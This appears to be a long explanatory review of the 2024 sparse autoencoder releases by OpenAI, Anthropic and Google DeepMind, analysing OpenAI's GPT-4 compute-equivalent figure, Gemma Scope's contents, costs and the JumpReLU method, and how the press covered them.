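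Larger SAEs generally did better on all three tests. Raising the number of active latents (k) made the explanations worse but improved the other two scores, at least until k approached the size of the residual stream. The tests can therefore rank the same SAEs differently. The researchers also admit that their choice of tasks in the first test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

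None of these tests measures what share of GPT-4's latents people can interpret. Gao and colleagues wrote that the majority of latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs seemed interpretable, even when the researchers looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. For GPT-4 they wrote only that they tended to find more complex features, such as a latent for algebraic rings and latents that respond to one concept in several languages. They list as a limitation that a large fraction of the random activations, "especially in GPT-4", are "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that the text at a random moment when a latent is active often doesn't match what the latent usually seems to mean. They thought that better techniques and greater scale might fix this.

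The post's "many activating with no clear pattern" is a stronger admission than the paper's "not yet adequately monosemantic", and much easier to understand. But OpenAI gave no figure to support "oft-interpretable", whereas Anthropic had at least compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons.

The post omits a limitation described in the paper. The researchers trained and tested their SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, a few sentences at most, and thought this might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. This could limit the monitoring that OpenAI hoped for, because the SAEs were not trained on examples of, say, a model misleading a user over a long conversation.

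### What outsiders could check

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Downloadable | Closed |
| SAE weights | Released | Not in the release |
| Viewer for the latents | Released | Released |

The description of OpenAI's code repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, lists no SAE for GPT-4 either. Other researchers have used what OpenAI did release. For example, Neuronpedia hosts the GPT-2 small SAEs and an earlier set that OpenAI made in December 2023.

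OpenAI released only the viewer for GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't count the dead latents, measure the loss of performance or try steering. Releasing the SAE's weights as well would not have helped much, because an SAE takes a model's activations as input and only OpenAI could extract GPT-4's. Outsiders could test the method on GPT-2 small, but the most striking numbers in the announcement are about GPT-4, and readers had to trust OpenAI on those.

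### The Superalignment team

A footnote in the paper attributes the project to the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer existed when OpenAI published the work. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced his own departure. OpenAI then dissolved the team and, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

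The post doesn't mention any of this, or even name Superalignment. It names four authors and includes Sutskever and Leike among the people thanked at the end. The paper lists both as authors, but its statement of contributions credits them with managing and leading the team, not with any of the experiments. Even that may overstate Sutskever's role in the later months, since Kahn's sources said he played no part in directing the team after November 2023. The paper also thanks another colleague, David Farhi, for supporting the work "after their departure", so the project continued after the team ended.

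Kahn also reported that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised. Half a dozen anonymous sources said that its leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. This may explain why Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to finish training the GPT-4 SAE, but neither Kahn nor the researchers make the connection, and an SAE of this size would have needed a lot of compute whichever team trained it.

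### The conference version

Gao and colleagues presented the paper in April 2025 as a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They changed their claims very little. The published abstract is the same, except that the copy on the conference page has "training code" instead of "code". The list of limitations is also unchanged, including the sentence about GPT-4's activations not being "adequately monosemantic". The published version omits the acknowledgements, which mentioned Sutskever's and Leike's departures, but keeps the footnote about Superalignment.

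The additions are more informative. Gao and colleagues now show three latents that they call cherry-picked and three that they chose at random. The cherry-picked ones are for dopamine and adenosine receptors, comparisons, and ratification in several languages. One random latent is fairly clearly about academies, although one of its passages is about a museum. Another is mostly active on computer code, with no other obvious theme. The third is active on patents about conductive layers, a description of a toy's turret and a sentence about brain chemistry, and it's hard to see what these share. All six have identification numbers below 65,536, so they almost certainly come from a much smaller SAE than the one for GPT-4.

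They also added a caption about an experiment on GPT-2 small, in which they replaced each latent's actual activity with what its word patterns predicted. At best, the model then predicted text better than a simple program that looks only at the previous token. But they acknowledge in the caption that most of what the SAE reconstructs "remains unexplained" by these patterns. This is partly because the patterns can capture only very simple regularities, and the researchers had no better method that required little enough computation to be practical.

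## What OpenAI meant by "10x less compute"

In its list of limitations, OpenAI wrote that passing GPT-4's activations through the SAE results in "a performance equivalent to a model trained with roughly 10x less compute". In the paper, Gao and colleagues described the result more narrowly, as "a language modeling loss corresponding to 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Both quotes describe the same measurement, but "performance" suggests everything GPT-4 can do, and the researchers measured only how well it predicts the next token.

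OpenAI spliced the SAE into GPT-4 only to test the SAE, and wasn't suggesting that anyone use the model that way. Researchers who only want to read the latents or steer with them can avoid the loss in performance by leaving the original activations in place or adding the SAE's error back, as Anthropic's researchers did.

### How the measurement works

The researchers ran the usual splicing test on GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, and measured the higher loss. They then worked out how much pretraining compute an unmodified model would need to reach that loss.

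This second step needs a scaling curve, which shows how loss falls across a family of models as training compute increases. OpenAI was unusually well placed to draw one because it had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, going down to about a millionth of its compute. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on these models. They presumably read the 10% off a curve through that series, but they don't describe the conversion or report either of the two losses.

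The result also depends on where they spliced in the SAE. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the damage grew with every later layer, even near the end of the network, where the reconstructions became more accurate. If GPT-4 behaves the same way, an equally accurate SAE halfway through the network might have scored better than 10%.

### The 98.2% in the footnote

Earlier papers, including Anthropic's 2023 work on a small model, had used a different score, the fraction of loss recovered:

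$$1 - \frac{L_{spliced} - L_{original}}{L_{zeroed} - L_{original}}$$

L_zeroed is the loss when researchers replace the activations with zeros. An SAE scores 1 if splicing it in leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activations does.

OpenAI's SAE scores 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote, "for completeness", because they thought the measure misleading. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text so far, which raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

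### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative because GPT-4's losses are not public. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Suppose GPT-4 follows this rule and has a loss of 2.00. A tenfold cut in compute multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.122, which raises it by 0.244 to 2.244. If the SAE adds this much loss, and this is 1.8% of what zeroing adds, then zeroing must add 0.244 / 0.018, or about 13.6.

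With those values fixed, each fraction of loss recovered corresponds to a share of GPT-4's compute:

| Fraction of loss recovered | Loss | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 2.01 | 87% |
| 99% | 2.14 | 27% |
| 98.2% | 2.24 | 10% |
| 95% | 2.68 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3.36 | 0.003% |

In this example, an SAE that recovers 90% of the loss leaves the model no better than one trained with about 1/30,000 of the compute. Nearly all the differences that matter are between 98% and 100% of loss recovered.

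The rule of Kaplan and colleagues is too simple in one respect. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A more realistic curve includes this irreducible part, E:

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

and the compute-equivalent becomes

$$\left(\frac{L_{original} - E}{L_{spliced} - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

If 1.7 of the 2.00 is irreducible and the other 0.3 is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss only to 2.12, and zeroing adds about 6.9 instead of 13.6. The formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, implies roughly this split and exponent for their own models.

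The second version is a little more believable. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5. In the first version the zeroed model has a loss of 15.6, which is possible only if it is confidently wrong much of the time. In the second its loss is 8.9, which is lower than uniform guessing would give.

The choice of curve matters even more when converting a measured rise into compute. A rise of 0.244 corresponds to 10% of the compute on the first curve and about 2% on the second. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by fitting a curve to GPT-4's own family, which covers a range that extends well beyond 10% in both directions. Using a curve from other models could make the estimate wrong by a factor of five.

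### A tenth of the compute is not a tenth of the size

OpenAI compared the weakened GPT-4 to a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which is not the same as a model a tenth of the size. The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the lowest loss for a given compute budget if they increase the two in equal proportion. By that rule, a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would have about 3.2 (√10) times fewer parameters and 3.2 times less data. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would use a hundredth of the compute.

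Even the 3.2 figure depends on how compute is split between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending more of any extra compute on model size, and under their split a tenfold cut in compute means about 5.4 times fewer parameters and 1.9 times less data.

### Would a larger SAE close the gap?

OpenAI put its estimate of "billions or trillions of features" right after the compute figure, so a reader could conclude that a large enough SAE would restore GPT-4's full performance.

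The paper's scaling formula gives some reason for doubt. With 32 active latents per token, the predicted squared error falls only from 0.30 at about 16.8 million latents to 0.25 at a billion and 0.22 at a trillion. The last two figures are rough, because they extrapolate far beyond the SAEs the researchers used to fit the formula. More active latents per token would reduce the error further, but would also make the description of every token longer.

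How much this matters depends on what the remaining error consists of. OpenAI's researchers thought some of it might be noise that the later layers ignore. If most of it is, the loss could recover even though the squared error doesn't. But in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the original activations with a linear formula. Pure noise wouldn't be predictable in this way. They take the finding as a sign that SAEs may systematically miss some of the structure in the activations.

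### What the figure cannot show

A loss is an average over many tokens, so the 10% figure doesn't show which of GPT-4's abilities suffered. The spliced model could have the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute but fail at different things. For example, one might keep its grammar but lose rare facts, while the other might be slightly worse at everything.

OpenAI published no breakdown. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues compared several kinds of text and found that splicing in the SAEs did the least damage on a set of mathematics problems, perhaps because they are so formulaic. It did the most damage on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, which the researchers attribute to having trained the SAEs mostly on English text. This suggests that the damage is uneven, but the comparison was between kinds of text, not abilities. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*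 (2025) repeats OpenAI's figure and says that nobody had adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect what a model writes.

The figure also doesn't measure whether people can interpret the latents. An "SAE" that copied the activations would have a compute-equivalent of 100% without making them any easier to interpret.

It also isn't a clean measure of how much information the SAE loses. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept Gemma Scope's SAEs fixed and trained small adjustments to the layers of Gemma 2 that come after the splice. The extra loss fell by 30% to 55%, even though those layers received the same reconstructions as before. At least that much of the extra loss must have come from later layers being unused to reconstructed input, since the information they needed was still there. They trained the adjustments to match the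 original model's predictions rather than the text, so the improvement isn't just from extra practice on the text.

This makes the 10% look somewhat less alarming as a measure of OpenAI's latents. A similar adjustment to GPT-4 might raise the figure without any change to the SAE, but researchers would then be studying a slightly different model from the one they set out to explain. Chen and colleagues also report that their method improves the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when the SAE is spliced in, which is closer to the kind of evidence the survey called for.

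#### Replacing several layers at once

OpenAI replaced the activations at a single point, and GPT-4 did all its earlier processing undisturbed. To trace a computation through the model in terms of latents, researchers would need SAEs at many layers, and the errors build up. Chen and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using an existing set of SAEs:

| SAEs spliced in | Loss | Loss after adjusting the model |
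|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five SAEs, the unadjusted model did worse than a program that ignores context and guesses from how common each token is. The drop from five SAEs to seven is odd, but the two sets are at different layers, so more than the number of SAEs changed.

Part of the problem is that each SAE receives activations that the earlier ones have already distorted. *ReSAE* (2026) tests a different way of training SAEs on four layers of a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B. When every SAE worked from the original activations, the loss rose only from 2.260 to 2.398, with 320 latents active. Keeping the loss down was harder when each SAE worked from the output of the one before. The 10% for GPT-4 is therefore probably close to a best case for explaining the whole model with SAEs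 of this quality.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured

The other two companies gave no compute-equivalent. Templeton and colleagues reported that each of Anthropic's three SAEs had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Variance explained is one minus the squared error on the scale used above, so 65% corresponds to an error of 0.35.

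Lieberum and colleagues chose the increase in loss as their main measure and unexplained variance as a second one. They trained several SAEs for each location in Gemma 2, with different numbers of active latents, so they published curves showing how the increase in loss shrinks as more latents are active. They computed the curves on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Because these results are curves, Gemma Scope has no single score to compare with OpenAI's 10%.

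| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2, three sizes |
| Location | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths through | Every layer and its parts in the two smaller models, three layers in the largest |
| Active latents per token | Fewer than 300 on average | A fixed number, k | Varies, with several SAEs per location |
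| Main result | At least 65% of variance explained | Loss equivalent to 10% of compute | Curves of increase in loss |

OpenAI's formula predicts an error of 0.30 for an SAE of about 16.8 million latents, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's SAE was more accurate than Anthropic's, whose error was at most 0.35. OpenAI never finished training its largest SAE. The 0.30 also assumes 32 active latents, and the formula gives 0.23 for 128, so an SAE can score better just by using more latents per token. The language models differ too, and OpenAI found that larger ones need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

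Less obvious choices also affect the scores. Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. both found that residual stream activations are harder to reconstruct later in a passage, so OpenAI's 64-token passages probably made its task easier. OpenAI also rescaled every activation vector to the same length, so all tokens counted equally. Anthropic and Google DeepMind multiplied all vectors by one constant, which gives more weight to tokens with large activations. In GPT-2 small, a passage's first token usually has activations more than ten times as large as the rest, and they are unusually easy to reconstruct. Google DeepMind excluded the special token that marks the start of a text, which should limit the influence of such activations on its scores.

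Variance explained is also a poor guide to loss. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a LessWrong post, reports that SAE errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. In *ReSAE*, the new SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but damaged the model's predictions less. So we can't infer from Anthropic's 65% how well Sonnet would have performed with the SAE's reconstructions.

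Google DeepMind's measure has a different weakness. The same increase in loss can be equivalent to losing a larger share of compute for one model than for another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that splicing raised the loss by about 0.08 for both GPT-2, from 3.96, and Gemma 2 9B, from 2.88. If both models followed the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, GPT-2 would lose the equivalent of a third of its compute and Gemma 2 about 42%. The true figures could be quite different, since each family of models has its own curve.

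Outsiders would struggle to convert Gemma Scope's curves properly. The more realistic scaling curve has three unknowns (E, a and b), and Gemma 2 comes in only three sizes. The curve would always fit three points exactly, so no data would be left to check it.

### Later use of the measure

Researchers have quoted OpenAI's result much more readily than they have adopted its method. Sharkey and colleagues cite the 10% as evidence that reconstruction errors are too high. They also cite a study in which splicing SAEs into GPT-2 small reduced its performance by 10% or 40%, depending on the SAEs' training data. The 10% for GPT-2 small is the share of performance lost, while the 10% for GPT-4 is the share of its training compute that would have been enough to match its performance with the SAE spliced in.

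Few have adopted the method, probably mainly because it takes a lot of compute. In a LessWrong thread about Google DeepMind's earlier Gated SAEs, Arthur Conmy, who worked on Gemma Scope, objected that researchers can't calculate a compute-equivalent from the SAE alone, because they also need to know how smaller language models perform. He expected the measure to be a "useful expensive alternative" to the fraction of loss recovered, but not a replacement. He also argued at first that it would not transfer well between different parts of a model, but withdrew this point after a reply. He said his team had used zeroing as a baseline mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and didn't defend it on its merits.

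*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *ScopeSAE* (2026) both still report the fraction of loss recovered relative to zeroing the activations. The metric does little harm when researchers compare SAEs at the same point in the same model, since it ranks them exactly as the raw loss would. But it misleads readers who treat a score of 98% as an absolute measure of quality.

*ScopeSAE* also describes a case in which neither measure would make sense. Its SAE lowered the model's loss instead of raising it, so the fraction recovered was above one, and a compute-equivalent would have exceeded 100%. Lieberum and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024, though *ScopeSAE* presents the effect as new. When they spliced SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 into the chat version, the loss on users' messages sometimes fell. Their explanation was that chat training teaches a model to write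 good replies, not to predict what users will type. A lower loss on users' messages therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has captured more of the model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measures more directly how interpretability affects the returns to compute. The researchers train models with a built-in module for concepts, instead of adding an SAE to a finished model, and fit scaling curves to measure the module's effect. Because they train the models themselves, they have the series of smaller models needed to compare compute.

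## Google DeepMind's announcement of July 2024

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, eight weeks after OpenAI's post. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported finding millions of features in one of their own models. Google DeepMind instead gave other researchers sparse autoencoders for studying Gemma 2 and suggested what they might look for, without announcing a discovery about the model.

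The post's title, *Gemma Scope: helping the safety community shed light on the inner workings of language models*, presents the work as a help to safety researchers, and so does most of the text. Lieberum and colleagues introduced "a new set of tools" and compared SAEs to a microscope that lets researchers see inside a language model. They hoped others would use the suite to tackle hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They also thought further research might help protect against deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents.

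Google DeepMind showed only one latent from Gemma 2. It is active on expressions such as "hot cakes" and "hit the nail on the head", and the company described it as "apparently related to idioms". Google DeepMind reported no steering experiments and drew no conclusions about how Gemma 2 thinks. Critics therefore have much less to dispute than in the other two announcements, but readers also have less reason to believe that the tools work.

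The microscope comparison is the boldest part of the post. A microscope enlarges what is already on the slide, whereas an SAE produces different latents depending on its size and training. Biologists can also test a microscope on objects they know, but nobody has a list of the model's real features to test an SAE on. Elsewhere in the post, the team was more careful, writing that researchers "hope" an SAE will find the features the model actually uses. But the team also stated as fact that any activation is a mixture of a small number of features. In the technical report, Lieberum and colleagues wrote only that several lines of evidence suggest this for "a significant fraction" of activations.

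Google DeepMind also wanted to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", an aim the other two companies could not have had. This would help both the field and Google, since researchers who choose Gemma will write software and publish results for Google's models rather than a competitor's.

### The post for developers

Google also published *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) that day on its blog for software developers. The post announced Gemma Scope and two other additions to the Gemma 2 family. Gemma 2 2B is a language model small enough to run on a laptop, and ShieldGemma is a set of classifiers that check what users type and what a model writes for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

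The tone is quite different from OpenAI's. Nanda and colleagues called Gemma Scope "groundbreaking" and said it offered "unprecedented transparency into the decision-making processes" of Gemma 2. The claim about decision-making goes too far, because an SAE shows which latents are active at one point in a model. To explain a decision, researchers would have to work out how latents at many points combine to produce it. The technical report lists this as unfinished work, and its open problems include how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers.

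The post is also a little misleading in presenting Gemma Scope alongside ShieldGemma, which developers could immediately put in front of a chatbot. Nanda and colleagues wrote that with all three additions, researchers and developers "can now create safer customer experiences", but they gave no example of Gemma Scope making anything safer. They stated a more modest aim for Gemma Scope itself, which was to help researchers discover how to build more reliable systems.

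Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum also worked on the technical report, which is worded far more cautiously. They shared the developer post's byline with a product manager and another engineer, so we can't tell who chose the post's wording.

### What the suite contains

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream after attention and the MLP have added their outputs to it. For the 27B model and the chat version of the 9B model, they trained SAEs only on the residual stream, at three layers.

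| Language model | Latents per SAE, at every layer and part | Latents per SAE, at selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 and 65,536 | Up to 1,048,576 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 and 131,072 | Up to 1,048,576 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | None | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The 2B and 9B models have 68 layers in total, and the team trained SAEs at three places in each layer, which makes 204 places. Two SAEs at each place make 408, and the remaining ones bring the total to 431, the "more than 400" in the announcement. The team also trained several versions of each SAE, with different numbers of active latents, and released over 2,000 SAEs in all.

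The post and the report both say the suite has "more than 30 million learned features" and that "many features likely overlap". The sizes in the report add up to about 34 million latents if each SAE counts once. Counting every version of each SAE would probably give more than 100 million, so Google DeepMind could have chosen a much larger headline number. The 30 million figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 16 million, because OpenAI's latents all belong to one SAE at one point in GPT-4, while the largest SAE in Gemma Scope has about a million. A concept that stays in the residual stream from layer to layer may have a latent in dozens of Gemma Scope's SAEs.

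The suite's main strength is its coverage. OpenAI had listed as a limitation that its SAE finds features at only one point in the model. Lieberum and colleagues argued that researchers need SAEs throughout a model to trace circuits, and that this may be necessary to explain behavior such as chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Covering every layer wasn't new. In the report's November 2024 workshop version, they listed earlier open releases, including OpenAI's SAEs for every layer and part of GPT-2 small. They claimed only to be the first to provide such coverage for a recent, capable model of 2 or 9 billion parameters.

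The team released some of the SAEs mainly to help researchers study SAEs. At one layer in each of the two smaller models, it trained SAEs of six sizes, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, so that others could see how latents split into more specific ones as an SAE grows. For the 2B model, it also released transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and should make circuits easier to trace. The transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than the SAEs did, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. The team didn't know why, but listed mistakes in its own code as one possible reason.

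Most of the SAEs are for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to chat. Researchers interested in chatbots can still use them. When the team spliced them into the chat version of the 9B model, the model's loss on its own replies rose only slightly more than it did with SAEs trained for that version.

### Licence, demonstration and tutorials

Anyone can download the SAEs from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Google DeepMind released them under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute them, even commercially, if they give credit. Gemma 2 is under Google's own licence, so anyone who runs the two together has to follow both licences.

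On the download page, Lieberum and colleagues linked to a tutorial on loading the SAEs and later added another on training new ones. They also released Mishax, the software they had used to access Gemma 2's activations. The Neuronpedia demonstration, which they called "beginner-friendly", uses Gemma 2 2B to introduce interpretability to people who don't write code. Visitors can browse latents and try steering.

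### How JumpReLU works

All the SAEs in the suite use JumpReLU, which the same team had introduced earlier that month. It is designed to determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, whereas a plain ReLU determines both together.

The example of French legal writing from the first section shows the difference. The encoder in that example subtracts 2 from every score. This keeps the six unwanted latents at zero but leaves the two useful ones at 3, below their best value of 3⅓. If the encoder subtracted only 1⅔, the useful latents would reach 3⅓, but three unwanted ones would become active at ⅓ each. A JumpReLU SAE can subtract 1⅔ and also apply a threshold of 1. The three unwanted latents fall below the threshold and become zero, while the useful ones, latents 2 and 5, stay at 3⅓.

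JumpReLU SAEs also have a different training objective:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents. Each active latent adds λ to the penalty whether its activity is 0.1 or 100, so unlike the L1 penalty, this one doesn't push activities down.

The thresholds are hard to train. Networks learn through small adjustments that lower the loss, but a small change to a threshold usually leaves the same latents active and the loss unchanged, so there is no basis for raising or lowering it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using the average loss over many tokens. On a few of those tokens, a latent's score is very close to its threshold. Raising the threshold would switch the latent off there, which would reduce the loss by λ each time but usually increase the reconstruction error. Training raises the threshold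 if the reduction is larger than the increase in error, and lowers it if the reduction is smaller.

In tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and often slightly better. They consistently outperformed Gated SAEs and were more efficient to train than either design. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three designs about equally interpretable. JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

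Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded in their paper that JumpReLU was "a mild improvement" over existing methods. In the post, Google DeepMind called it "state-of-the-art" and said it significantly reduced error. Both descriptions can be right, because the post compares JumpReLU with the original kind of SAE and the paper compares it with the best recent ones. But Google DeepMind didn't mention in the post that OpenAI's method was nearly as good.

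### What the suite cost

Google DeepMind wrote in the post that it had used about 15% as much compute for the release as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B. In the report, it compared the compute with that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and put it at over 20%.

The two figures agree under the common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the language models, gives the parameter and token counts for the 9B model, and OpenAI published the same counts for GPT-3.

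| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Gemma Scope's share | Cost of Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24 billion | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10²³ | 15% | 6.7 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Over 20% | Over 6.3 × 10²² |

Gemma 2 9B took more compute to train than GPT-3 because it was trained on far more text, but the comparison with GPT-3 sounds more impressive because GPT-3 has 19 times as many parameters.

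The 15% also depends on leaving out the compute used for distillation, as the team stated in the post. Distillation here means that Gemma 2 9B was trained to match the predictions of a larger model. *Gemma 2* implies that the larger model was the 27B one. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much compute as training it on that token, so producing the predictions would have taken about as much compute as the rest of the 9B model's training. Including it would roughly halve the 15%.

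Storage was also a problem, because the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which it compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The activations from a single place in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. Even so, the team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

These figures support the team's main argument for the release, that cost was keeping researchers outside industry from doing this kind of work. In the workshop version, Lieberum and colleagues hoped that training the suite once would save others from training SAEs "again and again". Researchers who use the suite do avoid that expense, but they also inherit its design choices, and any flaw in it can affect all their studies.

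### Caveats and open problems

Unlike OpenAI's post, Google DeepMind's has no limitations section, although the Neuronpedia demonstration has a part marked "Caveats and Warnings". In the technical report, Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "still an immature technique" and said researchers had many problems to solve before they could use SAEs for purposes such as fixing hallucinations or preventing deception. They also wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents.

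The omission does less harm than it would have done in Anthropic's post, because Google DeepMind claimed less and said that its hopes all depended on further research. But even readers who only want to use the tools would want to know that the people who built them weren't sure how to tell a good sparse autoencoder from a bad one.

The report's main text ends with 25 open problems, which Nanda compiled. Five of them come under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", meaning deliberate attempts to find out where SAEs fail. The most basic of these is whether SAEs really find the "true" concepts in a model. A related problem is whether SAEs combine concepts that the model represents separately. For example, a model might have separate representations of "red" and "triangle". If the two often occur together, an SAE could use one fewer active latent by learning a single one for "red triangle". A researcher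 who inspected that latent would find it perfectly interpretable but be wrong about the model. This kind of error had already occurred in toy models, and Lieberum and colleagues asked whether it also occurs in real ones.

Another group of problems concerns practical tasks, on which, according to its heading, researchers should compare SAEs with "fair baselines", meaning the best simpler methods. One suggestion is to compare steering by latents with steering vectors, directions that researchers can find without an SAE. Stephen Casper had wanted Anthropic to make comparisons of this kind. They matter more because SAEs take so much compute. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that steering vectors and probes don't, so an SAE that only matched them on a task would be a poor choice for it.

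The list doesn't cover all the hopes in the post. Two of the problems are about jailbreaks, but none is specifically about hallucinations or deception.

### Open models and larger models

In the report's introduction, Lieberum and colleagues briefly criticized many SAEs for modern models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, because they were for proprietary models, which makes it harder for the wider community to build on the work.

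The criticism is fair. Chen and colleagues could adjust Gemma 2 to work better with Gemma Scope's SAEs, but nobody outside OpenAI could have done that with GPT-4. Openness also makes mistakes easier to find. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the suite's successor, mentions "certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope" that a newer training method resolves. But the criticism also applies to Google, since Gemma Scope doesn't cover Gemini, its proprietary flagship.

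In a summary of its safety work that October, Google DeepMind (2024) argued that Gemma 2 was at a "sweet spot": small enough for academics to use fairly easily, but large enough to be interesting. There is some evidence that it was large enough. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1187, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1186. However, the Arena measures which answers people prefer, not how well models solve difficult problems. The base version of the 9B model solved only 37% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

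How much model size matters depends on what researchers want to know. Most open problems are about SAEs themselves, and a 9B model is probably large enough to study them. If SAEs can't beat simpler methods on a model that size, anyone who claims they can on GPT-4 should have to show it. The open suite was therefore more useful for questions about SAEs than a viewer for a better model.

Gemma Scope was less useful for studying the autonomous agents mentioned in the post's opening paragraphs. A small model may rarely carry out a deception complicated enough to be worth tracing, and the suite has SAEs at only three of the 27B model's 46 layers. Google DeepMind covered every layer of a 27B model in the 2025 successor and called such coverage essential for studying behaviour that appears only in large models.

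## How the press covered the releases

Most people who heard about these releases probably didn't read the companies' posts or papers. Sixteen pieces from 2024 give some idea of what they may have read or heard instead. Seven are about OpenAI's release, six about Google DeepMind's and three about Anthropic's. They include magazine articles, newsletters, a blogger's note and a podcast episode, but they aren't a representative sample of the press coverage.

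In the seven pieces on OpenAI, no writer reported that GPT-4, when run on the autoencoder's output, performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, though several came close.

### OpenAI and its departing staff

Wired published Will Knight's article *OpenAI Offers a Peek Inside the Guts of ChatGPT* on 6 June 2024, the day of the announcement. Former employees had just publicly criticised OpenAI, and Knight described the paper as an apparent response to them. He also discussed at length the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team until OpenAI dissolved it.

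The criticism may explain when OpenAI published, but it can't have prompted the research. OpenAI had already produced SAEs for GPT-2 small in December 2023, and Gao and colleagues had trained the GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. The departures also make the paper a weak answer to critics, since OpenAI had just broken up the team that did the work.

Two other pieces mentioned the departures. In a short blog note on 6 June, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that two of the paper's authors had left within the past month. A host of the podcast *Last Week in AI*, in episode *#170* (2024), said the paper seemed to be the pair's "last big piece of work" at OpenAI and added that Leike had joined Anthropic. That description gives them somewhat too much credit, because the paper lists them as managers rather than experimenters.

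The remaining four pieces did not mention that the people who had led the work had left OpenAI. Their departure was relevant even to readers who cared only about the technique, because OpenAI had said it planned to test its features on frontier models.

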